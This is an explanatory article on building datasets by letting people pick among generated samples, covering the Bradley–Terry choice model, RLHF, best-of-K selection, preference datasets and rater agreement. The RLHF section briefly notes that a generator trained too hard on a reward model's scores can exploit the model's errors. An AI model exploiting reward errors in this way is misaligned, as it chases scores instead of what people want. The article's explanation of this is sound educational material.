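# Building datasets by letting people choose among synthetic samples

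## What is selection of synthetic samples by preference?

Selection of synthetic samples by preference is a way to build a dataset from the output of a generative model, which trains on existing images, text or other items and produces new ones. The model produces several candidates, called synthetic samples. A person, called a rater, picks the one they prefer, and that sample becomes training data. The rater may be a paid annotator, a doctor or someone making pictures for fun. Many papers call this practice curation.

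People select synthetic samples by preference when they can recognise a good result but cannot write down a rule for scoring one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by two chatbots. Nobody can mark either poem as correct, as they could an answer to "Who is president of the United States?", but most readers can say which poem they like better.

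In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) see strong evidence that people have already curated much of the synthetic data on the web in this way, mostly while using image generators for their own purposes.

### One cycle

For example, a user types "butterfly going to the bathroom" into Midjourney, a commercial image generator, receives four pictures and asks for a larger version of one. Only the enlarged picture enters JourneyDB, a public collection of generated images.

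The cycle begins with a prompt, the text that describes what the user wants. The generator then independently draws K candidates, where K is the pool size. The candidates differ because generation involves chance. The rater compares them and picks one. The dataset builder stores the pick, usually with its prompt, and discards the other K − 1. After many cycles, a developer trains a model on the stored picks to make it more likely to generate similar samples. With a pool of four, a dataset of 10,000 images requires 40,000 generated images and 10,000 human decisions.

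Ferbach and colleagues point out that the model trains only on the chosen samples, without the losing candidates or any scores. The raters' taste therefore affects the model only through which samples are in the dataset. Raters may not have a dataset in mind when they choose. For example, the person who enlarged the butterfly wanted a picture of one.

### How choosing differs from labelling and rewriting

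Two raters can pick different goldfish poems without either making a mistake. This differs from labelling, where a person assigns a sample a category, such as "dog" or "spam", and a second labeller can check it. If the two labellers disagree, at least one of them has usually made a mistake.

A choice is also relative. People asked to choose the best of four poor images will still choose one, so their choices do not show whether any of the images were good. Some interfaces allow ties, including the one used for *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), a dataset of people's choices between two generated images. This helps only a little, because a tie between two bad images looks the same in the data as a tie between two good ones.

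Choosing is hard to distinguish from labelling when raters judge one image at a time. In *From Prompts to Deployment* (2026), five annotators labelled generated images of dogs in lifts, shown as a security camera would see them, but the labels recorded the annotators' own preferences.

Rewriting samples gives people more control over the result than selecting them. An editor can repair one false sentence in an otherwise good text, while a rater can only accept or reject the whole text. Selection also cannot add anything to a dataset that the generator did not produce. *SynthBio* (2021) describes a dataset that people built by revising machine-written biographies. Such a dataset is "only as good as the skills of the humans involved", and the paper warns that revision is unlikely to remove the subtler biases in machine-written text.

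### The Bradley–Terry model

Almost all the theory in this field rests on one assumption about how people choose. Each sample x has a reward r(x), a number standing for how much raters like it, and a rater who sees samples A and B picks A with probability

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If A has reward 1 and B has reward 0, the rater picks A with probability 2.718 / (2.718 + 1), or about 73%. The probability is 50% when the rewards are equal. It rises to 88% for a gap of 2 and 95% for a gap of 3, but never reaches 100%.

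The preference probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 101 and 100 also give 73%, so the scale has no zero point that separates good samples from bad ones. A sample can therefore have the highest reward in a poor pool and still be bad, as noted earlier.

With more than two candidates, the formula is also known as the Luce choice rule. The probability of picking a sample with reward r is exp(r) divided by the sum of the exponentiated rewards of all samples in the pool. If one image in a pool of four has reward 1 and the other three have reward 0, the rater picks the best one about 48% of the time.

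Researchers mostly run the model backwards. They collect many picks and search for the rewards that would have made those picks most probable.

The rule makes the strong assumption that the odds between two samples do not depend on what else is in the pool. Suppose the generator adds a near-copy of A to the pair above. The formula gives A and its near-copy 42% each and cuts B from 27% to 16%. But a rater who chooses first between the two looks, and only then between A and its near-copy, would still pick B 27% of the time. Near-copies can realistically occur when one generator answers the same prompt several times.

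Lambert raises broader doubts about the model because people's preferences drift and may not be transitive (someone can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A), and because a single number has to represent several separate considerations. Lambert still calls the model a useful approximation that often works well.

### Three uses of a choice

The simplest use of a person's choice is to keep the chosen sample, which is how images enter JourneyDB. The dataset then grows by one item per human decision, so the number of choices raters are willing to make limits its size.

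Developers also train a reward model on recorded choices to predict the reward of samples nobody has judged, then use its scores to decide which samples to keep. In the study of dogs in lifts, annotators judged about 300 images, and a classifier trained on those judgments sorted the remaining images with no further human work. *Human Preference Score* (2023) trained a similar classifier on the choices of 2,659 users of a public chat channel. According to Ferbach and colleagues, LAION-Aesthetics, a larger collection of images from the web, contains generated pictures that a reward model selected.

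Generating several candidates and keeping only those with the best scores is called rejection sampling, or best-of-K. Lambert uses "rejection sampling" when a developer then trains on the best candidates, and "best-of-N" when the developer gives the best candidate to a user without changing the model.

The third use is to change the generator so that its later outputs lean towards what raters liked. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect people's choices between outputs, train a reward model on them, and then adjust the generator by trial and error so that its outputs score higher. A penalty keeps the generator close to its starting point, because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a generator trained too heavily on its scores can exploit its errors.

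The penalty uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is the average, over samples from the new distribution, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. A generator that used to draw cats and dogs equally often and now draws 73% cats has moved by 0.11, and one that draws only cats has moved by 0.69. RLHF then maximises

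average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model,

where a larger β keeps the generator closer to where it began.

One variant, direct preference optimisation (DPO), adjusts the generator on the recorded pairs without a separate reward model. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes offline RLHF, which uses a fixed stock of choices, from online RLHF, in which developers gather new choices during training. Online raters judge the generator's current output, whereas a fixed stock may include choices between outputs it no longer produces.

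The three uses differ in whether they need the losing candidates. Someone who keeps only the chosen samples can discard the losers. A Bradley–Terry reward model and DPO both need the winner and loser of each comparison, so a project that stored only its winners cannot use either method later.

### Origins in interactive evolution

People were steering computer-generated images by picking favourites decades before today's generators existed, in a field called interactive evolutionary computation. Ordinary evolutionary computation keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each with a formula called a fitness function, and breeds the next population from the best ones with random changes. *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2001) defines the interactive version as one in which a human user replaces the fitness function, and traces it to the biologist Richard Dawkins. In 1986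 Dawkins bred insect-like line figures called biomorphs by repeatedly selecting which ones would reproduce.

*Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics* (Sims, 1991) extended the idea to full images. Each picture came from a formula that computed every pixel's colour from its coordinates. The program showed a grid of pictures, the user chose one or two, and the program made the next grid by randomly altering their formulas, for instance by changing an absolute value to a cosine. Sims left the scoring to a person because visual success is hard to measure automatically. The populations held 20 to 40 pictures, while an automatic search would often use 100 to 1,000 or more.

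In one experiment described in Takagi's survey, people lit a computer-generated figure with three lights, either by adjusting the settings themselves or by choosing among evolved versions. Choosing helped people with little or no design experience, but it gave experienced designers no significant advantage. Selection is appealing partly because it only requires people to tell good lighting from bad, which most can do even if they can't produce good lighting themselves.

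The weakness of this approach was that users tired after 10 or 20 rounds, which Takagi gives as the usual maximum. A screen can also show only so many images at once, so at Sims's population sizes a whole search comes to between 200 and 800 images. *Modelling the underlying principles of human aesthetic preference in evolutionary art* reports that systems with a human selector tend to make more appealing images than automatic ones, but they demand effort, tire the user and can be inconsistent over time.

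Researchers tried two main ways round this. One was to predict the user's ratings, an approach that resembles the later reward model. Takagi counted 16 papers on it, but cautioned that a personal preference is difficult to model perfectly and remarked that interactive evolution avoids the problem by treating the human as a black box.

The other way was to share the work among many people. *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) describes a website where anyone could take a published image and continue breeding it from where the last person stopped. Users published over 7,000 images from more than 140,000 combined generations, far more than one person could endure. However, most of the site's nearly 90,000 visits came from people who showed little interest in breeding images.

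Modern collection still resembles Sims's work. In *Pick-a-Pic*, the preferred image stays on the screen and a new one replaces the rejected image each round. However, the generator produces the new image from scratch instead of mutating the preferred one, so the user's choices do not affect what it generates next. Developers today usually want the record of choices, or a model trained on it, while Sims's users wanted a picture.

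### Four meanings of quality

Claims that selection improves the "quality" of a dataset are hard to assess, because the word has at least four meanings in this literature.

Realism, or fidelity, is how closely samples resemble real ones. *Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting* (2026) describes two automatic ways of selecting for it. One discards images that a trained classifier does not recognise as what they are meant to show, and the other discards images too far from real ones. Diversity is how much of the range of real or possible samples the dataset covers. Usefulness is how well a model trained on the dataset performs some later task. The reward in the Bradley–Terry model represents how much a sample is liked.

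Samples that people prefer are not necessarily realistic, diverse or useful for training. A thousand flattering portraits of one face could be realistic and well liked but have almost no diversity. A dog detector for security cameras might learn most from images of dim, half-hidden dogs that nobody would choose as a favourite. An image of a butterfly going to the bathroom can't be checked for realism against a photograph, because no such photograph exists.

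Selection by preference directly affects only how much raters like the chosen samples. It makes the dataset more realistic when raters favour realistic samples, and less realistic when they favour glossy ones. A rater comparing four candidates for one prompt cannot see how diverse the whole dataset is, so thousands of sensible picks can still produce a narrow collection. Measuring the dataset's usefulness requires training a model on the picks and testing it on the task.

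## How are people asked to compare samples?

A rater with eight generated images can pick the best one, compare them two at a time, score each one, or accept some and reject the rest. These formats differ in how much work they take and what data they produce.

| Format | Decisions for eight images | What it records | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the best | 1 | The winner, plus the seven losers if someone stores them | The order of the losers, and whether the winner is any good |
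| Compare every pair, ties allowed | 28 | Wins, losses and ties for every image | Whether any of the images is good |
| Score each from 1 to 10 | 8 | A level for every image | A scale that means the same to every rater |
| Accept or reject each | 8 | Which images passed | Any order among the images that passed |

### Picking one of four

Sun, Pan and colleagues (2023) collected 4,692,751 images for *JourneyDB* without asking anyone a question. They downloaded the public history of Midjourney's channel on Discord, a chat service, where users had enlarged the pictures they wanted. They kept only images generated from text alone and removed Midjourney's command codes from the prompts. Forty annotators later struck out prompt words that the 5,402 test images didn't show, but nobody checked the users' choices.

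JourneyDB can't show how much raters agree, because each choice came from a single user. It also leaves out the images users didn't choose, so it can't show whether a chosen image was slightly better than three other good ones or the only usable one. Users may also enlarge several images from the same set of four, as *Iteratively Prompting Multimodal LLMs to Reproduce Natural and AI-Generated Images* (2024) describes. JourneyDB has about 2.7 images per distinct prompt, and two images with the same prompt may come from one set of four or from separate attempts.

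*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) also took images from Midjourney's users, 331,955 in total, but recorded each user's pick along with the three rejected candidates, which were publicly available. Each pick therefore gives three pairs of a chosen and a rejected image, which a reward model can train on.

### Two images and a tie

*Pick-a-Pic* tested three formats: four images without a tie option, two images without a tie option, and two images with a tie option. It settled on the third, which did best on both user engagement and agreement between raters. Users selected the image they preferred, or a tie if they had no strong preference. In total, 6,394 users made 968,965 judgments on 66,798 prompts, or about 150 judgments per user.

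The quality checks mostly concerned how users behaved. Users had to log in with a Gmail or Discord account, and the developers banned people who judged unreasonably fast or ran several copies of the app at once. They also capped each user at 1,000 judgments, a limit they raised from time to time.

Because Pick-a-Pic keeps the preferred image on the screen, one striking image can appear in many pairs in a row, and prompts that hold someone's attention collect more judgments. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, found that prompts appearing more than 50 times made up only 4.7% of Pick-a-Pic's prompts but accounted for 34.9% of its examples. When the Pick-a-Pic team trained their own reward model, they gave less weight to examples whose prompts occurred more often.

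A tie is useful evidence that two rewards are close. Sheng, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *CropReward*, used it in a study where people compared different crops of the same photograph. They fitted a version of the Bradley–Terry model with a third outcome:

P(tie) = 2ν exp((r(A) + r(B)) / 2) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) + 2ν exp((r(A) + r(B)) / 2)),

where ν sets how readily raters declare ties. If ν is 0.5 and the rewards are equal, a win for A, a win for B and a tie each have a probability of one third. With a gap of 2, the better image wins 67% of the time, the raters tie 24% of the time and the worse image wins 9% of the time. A project that discards its ties loses this evidence, and the remaining pairs make raters look more decisive than they were.

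When several people judge each pair, the organisers also need a rule for combining ties with votes. In *TIT-Score* (2025), 15 annotators judged each pair, and an image won if at least eight of them expressed a preference and at least 75% of those chose it. An image with six votes to two and seven ties would therefore win, but a pair with seven votes to none and eight ties would go to senior reviewers, who recorded a tie if they couldn't settle it.

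### Scores out of ten

Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, released in 2022, came from a Discord bot that let volunteers generate images and rate them. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) gives the question as "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" The collection grew to more than 238,000 images and 176,000 ratings. The bot's setup instructions, which JD-P published as *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions Bot*, include lists of banned words and permitted channels, neither of which tests how carefully people rate.

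In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) counted 294 raters. The 50 most active gave 87.4% of the ratings. The median image had one rating, so agreement between raters is unknown for most of the collection.

Collecting one rating per image is a serious problem because people use scales differently. Suppose one rater gives most images between 6 and 9, and another gives most between 2 and 5. The harsh rater's 5 is higher praise than the generous rater's 6, but the dataset puts the 6 above the 5. A developer can subtract each rater's average score, but this only works if the raters saw equally good images. Webb and Picinali (2025), in *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation*, describe the same inconsistency in listening tests and say that comparisons give less measurement error and tire people less. *What Makes a Visualization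 Image Complex?* (2025) also reports trying direct scoring and finding it hard to keep scores aligned beyond a few dozen images.

A score also depends on the question people were asked. Taylor and colleagues point to AVA, an older collection of photographs from an online contest, where people rated how well a photograph suited a theme from 1 to 10. Photographs for themes such as fear tended to score lower, so a 5 in AVA may not mean the same as a 5 in Simulacra. The developer of a widely used aesthetic predictor nevertheless trained it on both sets of scores together.

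Ratings have the clear advantage of letting a developer compare images made from different prompts. Researchers still use them to study individual taste. In *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026), each rating comes with the rater's ID, so a model can learn that a particular person rates harshly.

Accepting or rejecting an image is a rating with two levels. It lets a rater reject every image in a bad pool, which neither picking a winner nor comparing pairs allows. But raters set their own standards, which can shift during a long session. Sheng and colleagues got a similar threshold from comparisons by including the uncropped photograph among the candidates and fixing its reward at zero. A negative reward then means that people would rather have left the photograph uncropped. Even the best cropping methods sometimes produced crops with negative rewards, which comparisons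 among the crops alone could not have shown.

### Paid annotators with written instructions

Wu and colleagues built the HPDv2 dataset with 50 contractors who labelled images for 20 yuan an hour and seven who checked the labels for 25. As a test, applicants ranked 300 groups of images, and 61% of applicants were hired. An applicant whose rankings differed from the checkers' could still get the job by explaining them well. The checkers reviewed at least 10% of later tasks to see whether the labeller's favourite was among the checker's top two.

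For the training data, one labeller ranked each set of four images from best to worst. Each ranking implies six pairwise choices, so 107,515 rankings yield 645,090 choices. A more heavily judged test set brings the dataset's total to 798,090. People therefore made far fewer decisions than that total suggests. Ranking also prevents a labeller from expressing circular preferences.

Under the written guidelines, labellers were to judge images by looks first, and by the match with the prompt when two images looked about equally good. In one example, for the prompt "A cat with two horns on its head", the guidelines ranked a well-drawn cat with elf-like ears instead of horns above a blurred and badly distorted cat.

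Ma and colleagues' dataset, HPDv3, has 1.17 million comparisons over 1.08 million images. Paid annotators made the new choices, except for the Midjourney picks. According to the supplement to *HPSv3*, their instructions were to weigh detail, artistry, aesthetics and other qualities together and choose the image they preferred. They were also to ignore image size and not judge by the prompt alone.

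To qualify, an annotator had to give the expected answer on at least 16 of 20 pairs, drawn from 600 that professional artists had already judged. Between 9 and 19 people then judged each pair. In two examples from the supplement, answers took 9.6 and 5.7 seconds on average, and the fastest took about one second, which leaves little time to weigh several qualities.

### Motivated users and paid annotators

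A user who writes a prompt knows what they hoped to see, including details they left out of the text, while a paid annotator has only the prompt. To measure the difference, the Pick-a-Pic team asked friends and colleagues to predict which image the original user had chosen. They scored only 68.0%, against 56.8% for random guessing (the scoring gives half a point when only the guess or only the answer is a tie). The team's reward model, trained on other choices by users, scored 70.5%.

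Results in the supplement to *HPSv3* support this. A reward model trained on the choices of Pick-a-Pic's users correctly predicted 70.6% of held-out choices from that dataset, compared with 64.4% for the same type of model trained on the choices of HPDv2's paid annotators. On HPDv2's own test choices, the model trained on paid annotators' choices did better, with 82.3% against 80.2%. Some of this gap comes from differences in the images and prompts rather than the raters.

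Motivated users also have a reason to choose honestly because they get the picture they pick, but nothing prevents a false vote. Wu and colleagues object that anonymous users make quality control and the study of bias difficult. Paid annotators can judge images they would never have asked for, and ten of them can judge the same pair, so researchers can measure their agreement. However, annotators' choices partly reflect their instructions, and a user who wanted horns might have chosen the distorted cat.

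### What agreement figures measure

How often two people agree depends heavily on which images they compare. On the HPDv2 test set, two people agreed on 78.1% of pairs overall, but agreement fell as low as 61.6% when the images came from two generators of similar quality and reached 93.1% when one generator was much better. Wu and colleagues report 65.3% agreement on another test set, made up only of images from Stable Diffusion, an open image generator.

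The Bradley–Terry model predicts this pattern even if everyone has the same taste. If each rater picks A with probability p, two raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². A reward gap of 1 gives p = 73% and only 61% agreement, while a gap of 3 raises agreement to 91%. Low agreement may therefore mean that people like different things, or just that the images are about equally good.

Reported agreement also depends on the measure used and on how ties are treated. For HPDv2, Wu and colleagues give a figure of 78.1%, while Ma and colleagues report an average "convergence" of 59.9%, compared with 76.5% for HPDv3. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), three annotators compared 400 pairs, and any two of them agreed 83.8% of the time when both chose an image. With ties counted as a third answer, Fleiss' kappa was 0.49, where 0 is the agreement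 expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Some projects also raise agreement by filtering annotators and comparisons. Ma and colleagues admitted only annotators whose judgments largely matched the artists', and trained only on annotated pairs with a confidence score of at least 0.95. This gives a reward model cleaner examples but removes the close calls, which the model also needs to learn to choose among several good candidates.

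### Collections in use now

The early collections are now mostly too old to show what people think of current generators. Pick-a-Pic's images, for instance, come from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and other models of that period. But researchers still train models on its choices. *FestDPO* (2026) uses the second version, with 851,293 pairs over 58,960 prompts, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses the user IDs in the first version to study the individual tastes of its 631 most active users.

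*When Preference Labels Fall Short* (2026) uses only the real images from HPDv3, not the human choices, and creates each losing image automatically by damaging part of the original. *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (2026) uses two newer sets, Open-image-preferences and Rapidata, which include images from the FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 model families.

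Several newer collections also record why people prefer an image. *Beyond Image Preferences* (Kuhlmann-Joergensen, 2025) points out that a choice alone doesn't show whether the winner had a nicer style, looked more real or matched the prompt better. Kuhlmann-Joergensen's company, Rapidata, collected 1.5 million annotations from more than 150,000 people, including ratings, prompt words that the image didn't match and maps of its faulty areas. For *DyCoRM* (2026), annotators first agreed on a list of criteria for each pair of images, then compared the pair on every criterion and overall. The developers kept a label only if more than 70% of annotators agreed on it.

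### How many comparisons are needed

Comparing every pair among K candidates takes K(K − 1)/2 decisions, which is 28 for eight candidates and 4,950 for a hundred. A knockout tournament takes far fewer, only seven for eight candidates (four in the first round, two in the second and one in the last). But it identifies only a winner, since the second-best candidate may have lost to the best one in the first round.

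Fully ranking eight images takes at least 16 pairwise comparisons in the worst case, even if raters never make a mistake, because there are 40,320 possible orders and 15 comparisons can distinguish only 32,768.

Real raters are less reliable than that. Suppose the best image has reward 1 and the other seven have reward 0. The best image wins each knockout match 73% of the time, so it wins all three only 39% of the time. This is still better than a single pick from all eight, where the Luce rule gives it a 28% chance. Comparing every pair gives each image seven matches, so one unlucky loss matters less.

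### Letting a program choose the pairs

Active selection reduces raters' work by using earlier answers to decide which pairs to show next. One method, ASAP, estimates each candidate's quality and the uncertainty of that estimate. For each possible pair, it calculates how much an answer is expected to change the estimates, measured by the KL divergence between the estimates before and after. It then chooses the set of pairs that links all the candidates and has the largest total expected change. Raters judge those pairs, ASAP updates its estimates, and the process repeats. *Streaming across viewing conditions* (2026) used ASAP in a video-quality experiment with 960 trials.

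*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues that the most useful pairs are near-ties. If one image is known to win 95% of the time, the answer carries 0.29 bits of information on average, while the answer for an evenly matched pair carries one bit. But part of that bit is the rater's randomness, so if earlier answers have shown that two images are equal, asking again gives the program very little new information.

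In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) got better results from the opposite approach, using two new methods that favour pairs with a large predicted difference in quality. For each prompt, they had 30 language models write a response, which gives 435 possible pairs, and obtained a judgment on just one pair. The new methods beat one that chose the most uncertain pairs, both for training reward models and for training the language model itself. The resulting datasets matched or outperformed those built with fixed rules while using as little as one-sixth of the judgments. However, the judge was a large language model, so the result doesn't show how much human work the methods would save.

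Active selection can lose its advantage when people make the comparisons. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested it on simulated control tasks, mainly with a computer judge that always chose the option with the higher reward. When a crowd of people made the choices instead, none of the active methods beat choosing pairs at random. One likely reason is that people disagree most about near-ties, so a method that selects them collects the least reliable answers.

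Sheng and colleagues instead kept every pair and varied the number of raters. Each of their 1,019 photographs had 15 candidates, which gives 105 pairs per photograph and 106,995 in total. Five AI models judged each pair first. Two people then judged the pair if the models were unanimous, and four or six did if the models were split, without seeing the AI votes. When the people disagreed, another annotator reviewed the pair, and the majority of human votes decided the label. With at least two judgments per pair, the 20 graduate students who did the work averaged more than 10,000 each.

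## What does one round of selection do to the data?

When raters pick favourites, the kinds of sample they like become more common in the dataset than in the generator's output. Ferbach and colleagues derived the size of this change for raters who follow the Luce choice rule and make a very large number of picks.

### The formula

Under the Luce rule, a candidate's chance of being picked is its weight, exp(r), divided by the total weight of the pool.

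Suppose the generator produces sample x with probability p(x). Sample x can enter the dataset from any of the K places in the pool. It occupies a given place with probability p(x), and its chance of winning from there depends on the K − 1 rivals. Averaging over all the rivals the generator might draw, and adding up the K identical places, gives

new probability of x = p(x) × H(x), where

H(x) = average of (K × weight of x) / (weight of x + total weight of the K − 1 rivals).

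H is therefore K times the sample's average chance of winning. A sample that wins one pool in K on average has H = 1 and stays as common as before. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) prove in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* that H always rises with the reward and averages 1 over the generator's output, so some samples can become more common only if others become less common.

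H also never exceeds K, because a sample's chance of winning can't exceed 100%. With a pool of two, selection can at most double how common something is, however strongly people prefer it.

The formula describes the samples people pick, not the model a developer then trains on them. Ferbach and colleagues assume that this model reproduces its training data perfectly, but real models do so only approximately.

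### A worked example

Suppose a generator answers a prompt with plain images 50% of the time, good images 30% and striking images 20%. Their weights are 1, 2 and 4, so their rewards, which are the natural logarithms of the weights, are 0, 0.69 and 1.39.

With a pool of two, a striking image is paired with a plain one half the time and is chosen over it with probability 4/5. It is paired with a good image 30% of the time and chosen with probability 4/6, and it is paired with another striking image 20% of the time and chosen with probability 1/2. Its average chance of being chosen is 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.70, so H = 2 × 0.70 = 1.4 and the share of striking images rises from 20% to 28%. The same calculation gives H = 1.1 for good images and 0.78 for plain ones.

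| How the dataset is made | Plain | Good | Striking | Mean weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.90 |
| Rater picks from 2 | 39% | 33% | 28% | 2.17 |
| Rater picks from 2, with 30% of choices random | 42% | 32% | 26% | 2.09 |
| Rater picks from 4 | 32% | 33% | 34% | 2.36 |
| Rater picks from a very large pool | 26% | 32% | 42% | 2.58 |
| Always keep the top one of 2 | 25% | 39% | 36% | 2.47 |
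| Always keep the top one of 4 | 6% | 35% | 59% | 3.12 |

With a pool of four, the size Midjourney shows its users, the three kinds become almost equally common.

As the pool grows, luck in the draw of rivals matters less. The average weight of the rivals settles at the generator's own average, which is 1.9 here, and the total weight of the pool comes close to 1.9 × K. The K above the line then cancels the K below it, leaving

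H(x) = weight of x / average weight.

This simply reweights the data by exp(r). Striking images make up 20% × 4 / 1.9, or 42%, of the picks. The ratio of striking to plain images rises fourfold, from 0.4 to 1.6, which matches the ratio of their weights. With a pool of two, it rises only 1.8-fold.

Even with an infinite pool, some plain images remain, because a rater following the Luce rule sometimes picks one. Good images do slightly better in small pools, where they compete with fewer striking images.

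When the pool is very large, selection reweights the data by exp(r), which Ferbach and colleagues point out is the exact solution to the RLHF problem from the first section with β = 1. A developer who trains on the picks would therefore reach the same distribution without estimating a reward.

Nobody can compare thousands of images at once, so it matters how quickly real pools approach this limit. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) studies the same choice rule for language models and proves that the KL divergence between the limiting mix and the actual one shrinks at least as fast as 1/K. For the three kinds of image and a pool of four, the bound is 0.086 and the actual divergence is 0.015.

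### How much the average improves

Ferbach and colleagues also prove a minimum improvement for each round:

new mean weight ≥ old mean weight + ((K − 1) / K) × (variance of the weights / highest weight).

In the example, the variance is 1.29 and the highest weight is 4. With a pool of two, the bound guarantees a gain of at least 0.5 × 1.29 / 4 = 0.16, which would raise the mean from 1.90 to 2.06. The actual mean after selection is 2.17.

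The proof explains why variance matters. For pools of two, the exact gain is half the average of

(difference between the two weights)² / (sum of the two weights).

Two images with the same weight contribute nothing, because it makes no difference which one the rater picks. A striking image and a plain one meet in only 20% of pools, but those pools supply 0.18 of the total gain of 0.27. To reach the simpler bound, the proof replaces every weight in the denominator with the highest one, as though each pool held only striking images. That makes the guarantee safe but low. (The paper prints the inequality signs in this step the wrong way round, but the result is correct.)

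*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) gives a stronger guarantee for very large pools, where the gain is at least the variance divided by the mean weight. In the example, this lower bound is 1.29 / 1.9 = 0.68, which equals the gain in the table. The earlier bound is only 0.32.

These results concern the mean of exp(r), which gives high rewards extra weight. The mean reward also rises, from 0.49 to 0.62 with a pool of two.

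### Careless raters

The Luce rule already lets raters pick the worse image sometimes, but some choices carry no information about taste at all, for instance because a rater clicks without looking. Suppose that 30% of choices are random. Random picks have the same mix as the generator's output, so with a pool of two the share of striking images is

0.7 × 28% + 0.3 × 20% = 25.6%.

Random choices reduce the gain from 8 percentage points to 5.6, and the guaranteed gain shrinks in the same proportion. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) extends the bound to datasets where some choices don't follow the raters' reward. When those choices are random, the formula reduces the guaranteed gain by exactly the random share. In the example, the guaranteed minimum for the mean weight is 2.01, and the actual mean is 2.09.

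*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) shows that when two groups of raters with different preferences share the work, the new dataset is a weighted average of what each group would have produced alone. The calculation here is the special case in which one group has no preferences.

A larger pool can make up for some carelessness. With four candidates and 30% of choices made at random, striking images make up 30% of the selected images, more than careful raters achieve with two candidates. But with 30% of choices random, that share cannot exceed 35%, however large the pool.

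Raters can also be inconsistent without choosing at random. Zhao and colleagues model this by shifting each candidate's reward by a random amount whenever someone judges it, which covers both changes of mood and differences between people. With a pool of two, these shifts bring every choice closer to 50/50. In a very large pool, they have no effect if they are equally large for all samples, because they raise the average weight of every kind of sample by the same factor, which cancels out.

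The result changes if opinions vary more about some samples than others. Selection can then favour samples that a few people love over samples that most people like better, because the weight is exponential and a high judgment raises the average weight more than an equally low one reduces it. Suppose that only the good images are divisive, and that their rewards follow a normal distribution around their typical value, with a standard deviation of 1. Their average weight rises from 2 to about 3.3. In a very large pool they would receive 43% of the picks, ahead of striking images at 35%, although their typical reward is still lower.

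### Always keeping the top sample

Best-of-K, which developers usually run with a reward model, corresponds to a rater who never picks the worse image.

With a pool of two, the dataset receives a plain image only if both candidates are plain, which happens 25% of the time. It receives a striking image if at least one candidate is striking, which happens 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the time, and a good image in the remaining 39% of cases. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the general formula, in which an output's share is the chance that no candidate beats it minus the chance that every candidate is worse.

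As raters become more decisive, their choices get closer to best-of-K. If all the rewards in the example were twice as large, raters choosing between two images would give striking images 32% of the places, up from 28%. With two images to choose from, that share cannot exceed 36%, however decisive the raters are.

Always keeping the top sample improves the average faster but moves the dataset further from the generator's original output. Developers measure this movement with the KL divergence and treat it as a cost, because a model that stays close to its starting point is more likely to keep its other abilities. For best-of-K, the cost is at most

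log K − (K − 1) / K,

using natural logarithms. The limit is 0.19 for a pool of two, 0.64 for four and 5.9 for a thousand.

Many papers had treated this expression as the exact KL divergence of the selected data from the generator's output. Beirami and colleagues disproved that with a generator that has two equally likely outputs. Best-of-K can at most produce the better one every time, so the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69, however large the pool. In the three-kind example, the true divergence is 0.14 for a pool of two and 0.56 for a pool of four. It can never exceed log 5, or 1.61, the value it would reach if every selected image were striking.

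The expression is nearly exact when the generator is unlikely to produce the same output twice in one pool, as with long texts. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) proves the same limit with a different method. Beirami and colleagues say this proof also covers continuous outputs, such as those of image generators.

Human choice changes the data less than best-of-K does. For raters following the Luce rule, the KL divergence in the example is 0.03 with two candidates, 0.08 with four and 0.16 with a very large pool. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) proves that this divergence never exceeds the gap between the highest and lowest rewards, whatever the pool size. Best-of-K has no such limit, because larger pools keep shifting the selection towards rarer outputs as long as the generator can produce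 better ones.

Aminian and colleagues also give an upper limit on how much the mean reward can rise for a given KL divergence. If rewards start at zero, the limit is the highest reward times the square root of half the divergence, so doubling the limit takes four times the divergence. In the example, best-of-four raises the mean reward by 0.57, against a limit of 0.73.

A simpler measure is how often the selected sample beats a fresh, unselected one. Beirami and colleagues show that the best of K samples wins at most K / (K + 1) of the time, or 80% for a pool of four. The fresh sample comes from the same generator as the four candidates, so it has at least a one-in-five chance of being the best of the five.

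### What selection costs and cannot do

Each pick discards K − 1 samples. In one experiment, Ferbach and colleagues generated 50,000 small images per round and kept 2,500, or one in 20, using a program in place of the rater. Larger pools bring diminishing returns. In the example, going from two candidates to four raises the mean weight by 0.19, and going from four to infinitely many raises it by only another 0.22.

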